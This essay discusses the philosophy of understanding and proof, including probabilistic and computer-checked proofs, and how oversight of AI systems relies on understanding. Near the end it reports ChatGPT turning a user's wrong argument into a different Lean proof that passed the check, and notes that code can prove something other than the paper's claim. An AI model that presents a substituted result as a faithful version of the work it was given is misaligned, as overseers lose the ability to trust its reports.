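In an earlier paper, *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan considers how scientists can use an opaque model to understand a phenomenon such as a disease. She argues that the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of outside evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) summarises her view as holding that a model can show only how a phenomenon might come about until researchers reduce that uncertainty. Sullivan adds that the fine details of the computation matter less than the higher-level features the model relies on.

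This is a good reason not to demand that scientists trace every calculation. But someone still has to find out which features the model relies on before anyone can collect evidence about them. An overseer may also want to predict what the AI system will do with its next request, and evidence about a disease would not let her do that.

### Understanding an argument without being warranted in its conclusion

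The AI system could have given a much worse rationale for its controller, such as that the concentration will never exceed 4 milligrams per litre because it will average 3.5 over each day. The chief engineer would fully understand this argument. She could restate it, apply it to other plants and show where it fails, since a day with 20 hours at 3 milligrams per litre and 4 hours at 6 also averages 3.5. But understanding the argument would not justify her in believing its conclusion, and a reader who understood it less well would be more likely to believe it.

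Understanding a good argument gives her warrant for inferring the conclusion from the premises, but not for the premises, such as the claim that the meter is accurate. The shift engineer may be warranted in believing that the controller is safe without understanding why, if he learned it from a colleague he has good reason to trust.

Some philosophers think understanding is a kind of knowledge, and they disagree with Kvanvig about cases of luck. Suppose the meter's calibration certificate is forged, and the forger made up the 5 per cent figure but happened to get it right. The chief engineer has an accurate picture of the plant, based on evidence that seems good to her. On Kvanvig's view, she understands why the concentration stays low, even though she is right by accident. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that such luck undermines understanding just as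 it undermines knowledge.

Duncan Pritchard and Hills agree with Grimm about the forgery, but think that understanding is compatible with another kind of luck. If a filing cabinet held one genuine certificate and nine plausible forgeries, and the engineer happened to pull out the genuine one, Pritchard and Hills would say that she understands why the concentration stays low but doesn't know why.

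In these cases the engineer's belief is at least reasonable, because she has no way of knowing about the forgeries. A defeater, which is a fact that removes or weakens an argument's support once a person learns it, can make such a belief unreasonable. Finn Dellsén argues that somebody who correctly grasps how a car engine works still understands it after receiving misleading evidence that her informant is unreliable. Similarly, if the chief engineer read a mistaken report that the meter's manufacturer invents its accuracy figures, her picture of the plant would still be accurate and she could still answer every question about it. But she would no longer have good reason to rely on the 5 per cent figure until she had checked the report.

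If Dellsén is right, an overseer can understand why a system is safe without being warranted in believing that it is. If Grimm is right, she cannot understand why it is safe without that warrant, so she has to establish that her premises are well founded before she can claim to understand. In either case, her understanding cannot replace evidence about the premises.

### Relying on an expert's summary

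An overseer will often read an expert's summary instead of the rationale. Testimony passes on knowledge easily. For example, a traveller who hears from a guard that the next train arrives at 4:15 then knows it too. But the philosopher Myles Burnyeat wrote that understanding "is not transmissible in the same sense as knowledge is". Teachers see this when students know what they were told but don't understand it.

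The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two explanations for why understanding is hard to pass on by testimony. Linda Zagzebski argues that people can only grasp something for themselves. Kenneth Boyd replies that people can also only believe something for themselves, yet testimony still passes on knowledge. Hills explains it better by treating understanding as an ability, which people can rarely acquire just by hearing about it.

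In Grimm's counterexample, a colleague arrives late for a meeting and says "traffic", and the listener seems to understand at once why he is late. But she already knew how traffic delays people, so she can also work out that he would have been on time if he had left earlier. The colleague supplied one missing fact to somebody who already had the relevant ability. Boyd similarly concludes that testimony can transmit understanding when the listener already has the right concepts.

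An expert might summarize the dosing argument by saying that the cap allows for a meter error of 11 per cent and the meter's error is at most 5 per cent. That could be enough for the chief engineer. The town's mayor must approve the controller but doesn't know how a flow meter affects the dose. Like the shift engineer, the mayor would get only a conclusion and a sentence to repeat.

The mayor's trust can still be warranted, but that depends on the expert's competence and honesty, so the mayor needs evidence about both. If the expert copied the 5 per cent figure from the AI system, the mayor is relying on the AI system without knowing it. The mayor is also unlikely to notice if the summary omits the assumption about the pump. And if the plant later installs a different meter, the mayor will not realise that the assurance may no longer hold, and will depend on somebody else to ask the expert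 again.

Whether to expose a town to the remaining risk is partly a moral question, and many philosophers find it odd to settle moral questions by deferring to others. One explanation is that people want to understand the answers to such questions, not merely know them. The mayor can reasonably take an expert's word for how likely an overdose is, but it would be stranger to take the expert's word that the town ought to accept that risk.

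### A definition in terms of what a person can do

Ethicists and legal scholars call for people to understand AI systems so that the systems will be fair and somebody will be liable for harm. Speith and colleagues (2024) observe that the field of explainable AI is nonetheless unclear about what understanding an AI system means. For a rationale, the most usable definition is one based on abilities, because other people can observe them:

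A person understands a rationale to the extent that she can apply it to the cases it covers, work out how the conclusion changes when a premise changes, and identify where the argument would fail. This assumes she has any outside facts she needs.

She can understand a rationale without believing its conclusion, and the conclusion need not be true. She also need not feel that she understands it, since the philosopher Henk de Regt argues that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. She does not always have to be able to put what she grasps into words. Lipton described using an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, to learn why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. He could explain it only by showing somebody the orrery. Similarly, an operator who could use a simulator to show what a stuck meter does would have some understanding of the dosing argument,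 even if he struggled to describe it.

Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. The shift engineer can apply the argument only to the case he memorised. The chief engineer can also find the meter error at which it breaks down. She would understand it better still if she could adapt it to a plant whose incoming water already carries 1 milligram of chlorine per litre. That leaves room for only 3 more, and dividing by 1.05 to allow for the meter gives a cap of about 2.85.

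## How a mathematical proof gives understanding and grounds for belief

Someone who understands a rationale can apply it to new cases and tell where it would fail. Two correct proofs of the same theorem can differ greatly in how much they help a reader do this.

### Two proofs about a chessboard

A chessboard has 64 squares. A domino covers two squares that share an edge, so 32 dominoes can cover the board. If we cut off two diagonally opposite corner squares, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62?

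A computer can find out by trying every arrangement. It scans the board row by row until it reaches an empty square. Every earlier square is already covered, so the domino for this square must extend right or down. The program tries both, moves on to the next empty square, and backs up whenever it gets stuck. With at most two choices for each of 31 dominoes, it tries no more than $2^{31}$ arrangements, or about 2.1 billion. None of them works, which settles the question if the program is correct.

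The second proof takes a few lines. Squares that share an edge have different colours, so each domino covers one black square and one white one, and 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. But opposite corners have the same colour, so sawing them off leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, which the dominoes cannot cover.

The search settles the question only for this board. For a 10 by 10 board without its opposite corners, the program would have to search again, through up to $2^{49}$ arrangements, or about 560 trillion. A reader of the colouring proof already knows the answer, because the same imbalance appears on every square board with an even number of squares along each side. She can also see that removing any two squares of the same colour, not just opposite corners, would have the same effect.

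She can also tell when the argument does not apply. If the two missing squares have different colours, the counts match, so the argument does not show whether dominoes can cover the board. The mathematician Ralph Gomory showed that they always can on an ordinary chessboard. He drew a closed path that visits each of the 64 squares once. The colours alternate along the path, so removing one square of each colour leaves one or two stretches, each with an even number of squares, that dominoes can fill end to end.

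### What makes a proof explanatory

Philosophers call a proof explanatory if it shows why a theorem is true as well as that it is true, but they have found it hard to say what this involves. In 1978 Mark Steiner proposed that an explanatory proof depends on a characterising property, which distinguishes the object in the theorem from related objects. If we replace that object with a related one and keep the idea of the proof, the result should change to fit the new object.

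One of his examples was the proof that $\sqrt{2}$ is not a fraction. If it equalled $a/b$, then $a^2$ would equal $2b^2$. Every prime appears an even number of times among the factors of a square, so 2 would appear an even number of times on the left and an odd number on the right, which is impossible. Replacing 2 with 5 gives a proof that $\sqrt{5}$ is not a fraction either. Replacing it with 4 removes the contradiction, as it should, because $\sqrt{4}$ is 2. The colouring proof also fits Steiner's account, because when the missing squares differ in colour, the colours balance and the impossibility disappears.

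Other proofs fit Steiner's account less well. In 1987 Michael Resnik and David Kushner gave the example of the theorem that a continuous curve that starts below zero and ends above it must cross zero. They argued that the usual proof does not meet Steiner's conditions, even though it seems to be explanatory if any proof is. In 2005 Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu looked for a case that did not depend on philosophers' intuitions. They chose the mathematician Alfred Pringsheim's proof of a nineteenth-century test for whether an infinite sum has a finite value. Pringsheim himself regarded the proof as explanatory, but they could find no characterising property in it.

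Philip Kitcher held that explanations work by unifying. On his account, the best ones derive the most conclusions from the fewest argument patterns. The colouring argument does well by this standard because it covers so many boards. But the search program does even better, since a single procedure settles every board, including those on which the colours balance. Hafner and Mancosu made a similar objection in 2008 with a real example, Alfred Tarski's mechanical procedure for deciding every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, order and elementary logic. The procedure unifies a great many results, but some mathematicians in the field avoid it because it gives them so little insight.

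Resnik and Kushner concluded that whether a proof explains depends on what its reader wants to know. This is plausible, and it suggests that we can judge a proof by what a particular reader can do after reading it, without a general theory of explanation.

### Answers without understanding

William Thurston, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, thought that mathematicians mainly produce understanding. His *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) discusses the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it with a massive computation. Thurston attributed the resulting controversy to people's desire for a proof they could understand, and thought it had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He compared them to people new to computers who print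 out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they did not really want the list.

Thurston had better evidence from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and assumed that other mathematicians wanted the answers. Within a couple of years they were leaving the field, although many interesting questions remained. He thought this was partly because his papers were hard to read and relied on background few readers had. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he sent notes on his way of thinking to about 1,200 people. Readers found the notes inspiring, but a typical complaint was that a seminar had spent three weeks filling in the details of a single section.

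Thurston was also defending himself. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example, describing it as a grand insight with insufficient hints of a proof. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote Thurston's essay often forget he was responding to this criticism. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), Jaffe and Quinn warned that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience. They also thought he wanted less emphasis on rigour, but he had explicitly denied wanting to weaken the standard of proof. He wanted mathematicians to write proofs so clearly that any weakness would be easy to detect.

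In 1999, Yehuda Rav drew a sharper distinction between answers and understanding. He imagined an oracle that could say whether any mathematical statement is true, as Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) recount in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*. Rav thought it would be the end of mathematics, even though it would seem to give mathematicians everything they could want. Mathematicians invent concepts and methods while looking for proofs, and with an oracle they would have no need to look. If they asked about the sawn chessboard, it would answer "no" without anyone having to think about colours.

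Rav was probably too pessimistic, because a curious mathematician could use the oracle as a source of data. There are 2,016 ways to remove two squares from a chessboard. If she asked about all of them, the oracle would answer that dominoes can cover the remaining squares in 1,024 cases. She might then notice that these are exactly the cases in which the missing squares differ in colour, but she would still have to find out why. If she had good evidence that the oracle was reliable, she could reasonably believe all 2,016 answers without understanding any of them.

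### The standard view of proof

The colouring proof leaves many details to the reader. A more exact version labels each square by its row $i$ and column $j$, and gives it a score of $(-1)^{i+j}$, which is 1 if $i+j$ is even and −1 if it is odd. The two squares under a domino always score 1 and −1, so any area that dominoes can cover has a total score of 0. The full board also scores 0. The missing corners, at (1, 1) and (8, 8), score 1 each, so for the sawn board $B$

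$$\sum_{(i,j)\in B} (-1)^{i+j} = -2.$$

A fully formal proof would define numbers, pairs and sums within a system of axioms, and divide the argument into steps small enough for a machine to check each one against fixed rules.

According to what philosophers call the standard view, an informal proof is good because somebody could turn it into a formal one. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, describes this view as almost an orthodoxy among mathematicians and attributes its popularity to the influence of Bourbaki, a group of mainly French mathematicians. Its supporters differ over the details. Hamami formulates it as the claim that a proof is rigorous if and only if mathematicians could routinely translate it into a formal proof. Jody Azzouni holds that an informal proof indicates that a formal derivation exists, without necessarily containing the information needed to write it.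 He thinks this explains why mathematicians agree so widely about which proofs are correct. Avigad (2019), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, allows that formalising a correct proof may take considerable work, including filling gaps and fixing small errors.

The best evidence for the standard view is how well formalisation has worked. Avigad notes that people formalising an established theorem hardly ever question whether it can be done, only how best to do it and how long it will take. When they find a problem, they treat it as an error or omission in the original proof, not as a sign that a sound argument cannot be formalised.

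Critics reply that mathematicians rarely formalise their proofs, so formalisation can hardly be what convinces them. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) argues that supporters of the standard view must at least justify their claim that a machine could record and check the derivation they have in mind. Another difficulty is that most informal proofs have many possible formal versions, and *Accepted proofs* (2023) asks which one is supposed to be correct. Avigad thinks this variety is an advantage, because a reader who wants to know that some derivation exists has more ways of being right.

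### Whether formal correctness gives a proof its value

Weatherall and Wolfson reject the standard view more thoroughly. They argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof's epistemic value, by which they mean its ability to do what mathematicians need proofs to do. They consider the question urgent because AI systems may be able to generate many correct proofs.

Weatherall and Wolfson's case against sufficiency is fairly easy to accept. A program could prove millions of theorems about chessboards with randomly chosen squares missing, and mathematicians would learn almost nothing from them. A correct proof of an interesting theorem may also be impossible for anyone to follow. Weatherall and Wolfson add that much of the most important work goes into definitions. They quote the mathematician Yuri Manin, who thought the main difficulty in checking a proof was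 usually working out what its author meant. The overseer has a similar difficulty with specifications.

It is harder to show that a proof need not be formalisable. Weatherall and Wolfson concede that they have no example of an accepted proof that could not be captured in any formal system, and they doubt that anyone could offer one. They argue instead that no particular system is necessary. For example, Gerhard Gentzen proved that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent by using a principle that goes beyond those axioms. Also, when mathematicians dispute a new proof, they look for counterexamples and try the new methods on other problems, and they seldom settle the dispute by formalising the proof.

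Weatherall and Wolfson also argue that even mistaken proofs can be valuable. In 1895 Henri Poincaré founded the field of algebraic topology with a paper so full of errors that he wrote five supplements to it. He claimed that any three-dimensional space sharing certain algebraic features with a sphere must have the same basic shape as one. This was false, but the mistake led him to a counterexample and then to a better question, the Poincaré conjecture. Work on the conjecture and related problems earned four Fields Medals.

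Supporters of the standard view can reply that it was only ever about justification. They can agree that proofs have other kinds of value and that Poincaré's argument was fruitful, but deny that it was a proof. Avigad himself thinks that understanding matters a great deal, but he challenges those who separate rigour from formalisation to explain what else makes an informal proof correct, and why correct proofs can so reliably be formalised.

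Weatherall and Wolfson answer the second part of this challenge by treating logic as a mathematical model of how mathematicians reason, which logicians adjusted until it fitted. Mercury's orbit departs slightly from the one Newton's theory predicts, and this is a flaw in the theory. Similarly, if mathematicians came to accept a result that no known system could formalise, Weatherall and Wolfson expect that logicians would look for a better system.

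The defenders have the stronger argument about Poincaré, because his error gave mathematicians something to investigate but no good reason to believe his false claim. Weatherall and Wolfson largely grant this. They say that incorrect proofs alone cannot justify anything, and that justification comes from the whole process of proposing, testing and correcting arguments. But they are right that a formal derivation is rarely anyone's reason for belief. A reader believes the chessboard theorem because she has seen that each domino covers one square of each colour. Her judgement may be correct because a formal derivation exists, but the derivation's existence does not explain how she was able to make that judgement.

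### Why mathematicians reject a nearly certain test

Don Fallis uses tests for prime numbers to show that mathematicians do not accept every method whose error rate is low enough to give grounds for belief. If such grounds were all they wanted from a proof, they should accept any such method. The simplest way to establish that a number $n$ is prime is trial division, which checks that no whole number from 2 up to $\sqrt{n}$ divides it exactly. This is a deductive proof, but a 30-digit number can require up to about $10^{15}$ divisions.

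In 1980 Michael Rabin published a much faster test, based on work by Gary Miller. It looks for witnesses, which are numbers smaller than $n$ that prove $n$ is composite, or not prime, without revealing its factors. One way to find a witness uses the fact that if $n$ is prime and $a$ is a smaller positive whole number, $a^{n-1}$ always leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$. For example, $2^{14}$ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15. So 2 is a witness against 15. Rabin's test adds a further condition that catches more composite numbers. He proved that at least three-quarters of the numbers below a composite $n$ are witnesses, so if somebody picks $k$ of them at random, the probability that a composite number escapes is at most

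$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^k.$$

With 20 picks, this is less than one in a trillion. The chance that a number that has passed is composite also depends on how likely it was to be composite beforehand, but more picks can make that chance as small as anyone likes.

Mathematicians are willing to use numbers that pass Rabin's test in encryption, but they do not count the test as a proof that a number is prime. In *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, Fallis (2002) looks for a good reason for this and finds none. The risk of error alone is not enough, because people and computers also make mistakes in deductive proofs. Fallis argues that Rabin's test can be more reliable than a proof by trial division because it needs far fewer calculations. It is also less vulnerable to a single mistake. If a composite number has only one divisor in the range that trial division covers, one mistake at that divisor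 makes the number look prime. Rabin's test would have to miss a witness on every pick to get the same wrong result.

The desire for understanding does not explain why mathematicians reject Rabin's test as proof either. The test gives little insight into why a number is prime, but so does trial division, which they accept. Fallis concludes that mathematicians value understanding but do not require it.

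Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, proposes another explanation, that mathematicians want proofs to be transferable, meaning that the steps alone can convince an expert. A deductive proof can do this, but a record of Rabin's test cannot, because the reader must also know that the author chose the numbers at random.

The number 91 is composite (7 × 13), but 18 of the numbers below it are not witnesses against it. Suppose an author deliberately picks five of these, 9, 10, 12, 16 and 17, and reports that none of them is a witness. The report is true, and any reader can confirm it by calculation. It misleads only a reader who trusts the author to have picked the numbers at random. By the rule of three-quarters, five random picks have less than one chance in 1,000 of missing every witness against a composite number, so she would take the report as strong evidence that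 91 is prime. She could repeat the test with her own random numbers, but her evidence would then be her own test and not the author's.

According to Easwaran, transferability matters to mathematicians as a community. A mathematician working alone, who knows that she picked her numbers at random, has no reason to doubt the result. Easwaran leaves open whether transferability is important enough to keep as a requirement. Fallis has since accepted that shared goals matter, but he denies that they explain why mathematicians completely reject probabilistic proofs.

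Transferability also differs from explanation. A reader can check every division in a complete record of trial division, so the record is transferable in principle, but it explains very little. The colouring proof is both transferable and explanatory. The record of the domino search would be transferable only to someone patient enough to read it.

### Whether a flawed proof can justify belief

Transferability seems too strict if it requires every step to be right, because experts sometimes accept proofs that contain mistakes. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Fallis notes that mathematicians took eleven years to find the error. Was a careful reader who checked Kempe's argument in 1885 and found nothing wrong justified in believing the theorem?

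Silvia De Toffoli would say that the reader of 1885 could be justified in believing the theorem. She uses the term "simil-proof" for an argument that appears to be a proof and has no obvious errors, though it may later prove fallacious. A simil-proof can justify belief even if it cannot be formalised. After Percy Heawood published the flaw in Kempe's argument in 1890, people who learned of it were no longer justified in relying on the proof. The theorem is true, so the reader of 1885 had a justified true belief. Many philosophers would still deny that she knew the theorem, because she was right partly by luck.

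Weatherall and Wolfson would give her less credit, since they think an incorrect proof cannot justify anything by itself. They define mathematical correctness as what would survive indefinite scrutiny. That may be the right standard for a theorem, but no reader can wait for such scrutiny to end, so De Toffoli's view is more useful for judging what a person ought to believe now. Similarly, an overseer's trust in an AI system can be justified without being well-grounded.

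*Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics* (Hamami, 2020) distinguishes proofs with repairable mistakes, which mathematicians should correct, from proofs that nobody can repair, which they should reject. To tell whether a mistake is repairable, a reader needs to know what each step contributes to the argument.

### How understanding makes long proofs reliable

Avigad starts from a problem for the standard view that he supports. Formal derivations are long, and one wrong step is enough to spoil them. If a reader has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging each step, and her mistakes are independent, her chance of judging all $n$ steps correctly is

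$$0.99^n.$$

Mathematicians are right about proofs far more often than a simple calculation suggests. If they have a 99 per cent chance of judging each step correctly, independently of the others, their chance of judging every step correctly is about 37 per cent for 100 steps and less than 2 per cent for 400. Even a simple result in number theory can require thousands of steps when derived formally. An informal proof contains less information than the formal derivation, which should make mistakes even more likely.

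His answer is that mathematicians follow the plan of a proof rather than judging it as a long string of equally important steps. Similarly, a reader of *Pride and Prejudice* can reliably describe the characters' motives but not say how often the letter "p" occurs. Mathematicians have also developed ways of writing and reading proofs that make following the plan more reliable.

A proof can give understanding and grounds for belief by reducing what the reader has to check. For example, every whole number greater than 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order. Something very similar holds for the Gaussian integers, the numbers $a + bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i^2 = -1$. A reader who knows the proof for whole numbers can concentrate on what might differ for the Gaussian integers, such as whether division still leaves a suitably small remainder. Dividing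 a proof into lemmas, smaller results that support the main one, has a similar effect, because the reader can check each lemma separately and then use it without remembering its proof. If a lemma turns out to be wrong, somebody may be able to replace it without changing the rest of the proof.

A second way is to make mistakes easy to see. Avigad recalls a talk in which Jon Borwein showed a computer's answer to a complicated sum. Every term was zero or more, but the answer was negative, so it was obviously wrong. Mathematicians expose their claims to this kind of check by stating them as generally as possible, which makes counterexamples easier to find. For example, the colouring argument shows only that the colours must balance if dominoes are to cover a board, so a reader who understands it will doubt the claim that dominoes can cover every balanced board. She can refute that claim by removing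 the two neighbours of a corner square, which have the same colour, and two squares of the opposite colour elsewhere. The colours still balance, but no domino can cover the corner.

A result is also more credible if it can be reached in several independent ways. If a mathematician has three independent ways to obtain a result, each with a 25 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 64. Independence is essential because three proofs that use the same lemma all fail if that lemma is false.

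These methods fit Thurston's observation that people are poor at checking formal correctness but good at noticing possible weaknesses. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes how experienced mathematicians judge the "smell" of an argument before checking it line by line. One misplaced sign can invalidate a long calculation, but if the proof has a clear strategy for dealing with its main difficulties, a reader has reason to think that a local mistake is repairable. If the colouring proof mistakenly said that 32 black squares remained instead of 30, a reader who understood it would see that swapping the colours does not affect the argument. Understanding dominoes would not help anyone notice that the search program had skipped a branch, because its result would look exactly the same.

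So understanding helps justify belief in a theorem, besides being valuable in itself. *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* (Larvor, 2022) argues that Avigad's observations do not threaten critics of the standard view, who could use them to explain how informal proofs succeed without appealing to formal ones.

Understanding can also make readers careless. Klowden and Tao acknowledge that mathematicians often barely check a plausible argument, but are very sceptical of a surprising one even if it is correct. Careful reading also sometimes misses mistakes. Fallis cites a case in which two groups of topologists claimed to have proved results that contradicted each other. Mathematicians examined both proofs closely and could not find a mistake in either. They knew that at least one proof was wrong only because the results conflicted.

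## Proofs that machines have checked and nobody understands

A computer checks every step of a proof, however plausible the conclusion looks, so it can catch mistakes that careful mathematicians miss. It can also check far more steps than anyone could read. As a result, mathematicians are now almost certain that some theorems are true but cannot explain why.

### The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

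Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 by repairing Kempe's failed argument. Suppose some map needs five colours, and take the smallest such map. If it contained a country with only three neighbours, we could shrink that country to a point. The new map would have fewer countries, so four colours would be enough for it. We could then restore the country in a colour that none of its three neighbours has, so the original map would not need five colours.

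Every map contains a country with at most five neighbours, so the proof would be complete if similar arguments ruled out four neighbours and five. Kempe's argument works for four but not for five. Instead of a single country with five neighbours, Appel and Haken used a list of nearly 2,000 groups of countries. They showed that the smallest five-colour map would have to contain at least one of these groups, and a computer checked that it could not contain any of them. In 1978 Haken told a congress of mathematicians that the computer could also print the full proof, perhaps on 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" (quoted in Gamburd, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, 2026).

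The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this result changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. They had expected proofs to be surveyable, but nobody had read the computer's part of this one. They believed it because they had evidence that the machine and its program were reliable, much as a physicist does for an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that our knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical. He compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician so brilliant that his colleagues accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. We have better reasons to trust computers than the Martians have to trust Simon, but those reasons are not part of the proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that relying on such evidence is not new, because anyone who does a long calculation by hand also relies on evidence that she calculates reliably.

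Tyler Burge gave a different reply in 1998, arguing that people are entitled to believe what others intelligibly tell them without first gathering evidence that the speaker is reliable, as long as they have no reason for doubt. In his view, hearing the words gives a listener access to the message but does not justify her belief. He argued that people can be entitled to rely on a computer in the same way, so someone who learns a theorem from a machine need not know it empirically.

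A reader loses this entitlement if she encounters a defeater, such as news of a bug in the program. She then needs evidence that the bug did not affect the result, which is the kind of evidence Tymoczko had in mind. Whichever of them is right, she may have good grounds for believing the theorem without seeing why four colours are enough.

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent. His proof depended on long computer calculations. A panel of twelve referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not check all the calculations. A leading journal published the proof in 2005 anyway. Hales had already started a project, Flyspeck, to rewrite the proof so that a proof checker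 could verify it, and the project succeeded in 2014.

Flyspeck settled the referees' doubts about the calculations. Gamburd points out that people had devised the strategy of both proofs and could explain it to one another.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians did not know whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow could become infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that it can. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours. OpenAI published a 166-page paper and 616,000 lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a small program called the kernel can check.

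Mathematicians generally believed the result because the Lean code passed this check. But they learned little from the paper, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper "is not written for humans". It does not explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how one idea leads to the next. He expected it could help the field after serious rewriting.

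A proof made with AI does not have to be this hard to understand. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the same problem with AI tools, and Gamburd reports that Buckmaster explained their main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour telephone call. Knowing the main ideas falls far short of checking the proof, and Buckmaster told NPR that their write-up was rushed.

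The checking itself was remarkably quick. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) starts from a rule of thumb that a person needs 40 hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, 166 pages would take 132,800 hours. OpenAI formalised them in 17. The factor of 20 is a guess, and many AI agents can work in parallel during those 17 hours, but the saving would be very large even if the estimate were ten times too high.

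### Four derivatives in the text, five in the code

A reader might assume that the Lean code is the paper's argument in another language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, showed that it is not. They begin with a much simpler theorem, that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. A user gave ChatGPT a supposed proof that factorised $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and claimed that neither factor is negative. This is wrong, since at $x = 0$ the product is −1 while $p(0)$ is 1. The user asked for the argument in Lean, and ChatGPT returned a proof based on the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Lean accepted it. The theorem is true and the check was genuine, but the user's argument is still wrong.

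In the Navier–Stokes paper, one mismatch concerns a function $F$ on a square whose opposite edges are joined, so that a wave leaving one side re-enters at the other. Let $N$ be the operation that takes a function's rate of change in a certain fixed direction, and $N^{-1}$ the operation that undoes it. The paper needs to know that $N^{-1}F$ is not too large or too jagged. Write $\|F\|_{r}$ for the greatest size that $F$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$ reaches. For every whole number $m \ge 0$, the paper claims that

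$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{m+4},$$

while the closest estimate in the Lean code amounts to

$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{m} \le K_m\,\|F\|_{m+5},$$

where $C_m$ and $K_m$ do not depend on $F$. The paper uses four extra derivatives of $F$ and the code uses five.

The difference comes from two ways of adding up waves. We can write $F$ as a sum of waves, each with a frequency $k$. If $F$ has $m+4$ bounded derivatives, the wave at frequency $k$ has a strength of at most about $1/|k|^{m+4}$. Undoing $N$ can multiply this strength by about $|k|$, and taking $m$ derivatives multiplies it by up to about $|k|^m$. So each wave contributes at most about

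$$|k|^{m}\cdot|k|\cdot\frac{1}{|k|^{m+4}} = \frac{1}{|k|^3}.$$

The number of waves with frequency near $|k|$ grows in proportion to $|k|$, so together they contribute about $1/|k|^2$, which has a finite sum over all frequencies. With only three extra derivatives, they would contribute about $1/|k|$, and this method would give no finite bound. Four are therefore enough, but the Lean code requires a fifth because it uses a different sum, whose terms shrink like $1/|k|^4$.

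The code's limit on $N^{-1}F$ is looser than the paper's. For a wave that repeats 100 times across the square, each derivative multiplies the height by $2\pi \times 100$, or about 628, so the code's limit is about 628 times looser, apart from the constants. A looser limit can still be good enough for the final theorem.

Because of this mismatch, Bastounis and colleagues deny that the Lean code verifies the written proof, but they say they make no claim about whether the proof is correct. In another of their examples, an estimate of the fluid's pressure, the code proves a different bound by a substantially different argument. Hansen himself thinks the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, a mathematician who works through all 166 pages will be studying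 an argument that Lean has not checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can do that for every case. This is another worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out faithful translations of particular papers. AI can also help find unfaithful translations. When they asked ChatGPT to compare the paper's lemma with the code, it identified the extra derivative in under four minutes.

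### What the Riemann certificate covers

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but this time there was no paper to compare with the code.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, $\zeta$, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, and it states that for every complex number $s$ other than 1 and the negative even numbers,

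$$\zeta(s) = 0 \ \Rightarrow\ \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

In other words, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero lies on a single vertical line.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the wording. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the code's final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, so the AI system could not have proved a more convenient version of the problem instead. The chief engineer at the water plant has no such library to consult when somebody writes a specification for her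 controller.

The joint statement covers only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's code contains four further theorems, which extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions, functions that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and that nanoda, a kernel written independently of Lean's own, accepted the full proof. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians often use the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for a broader claim than these theorems make.

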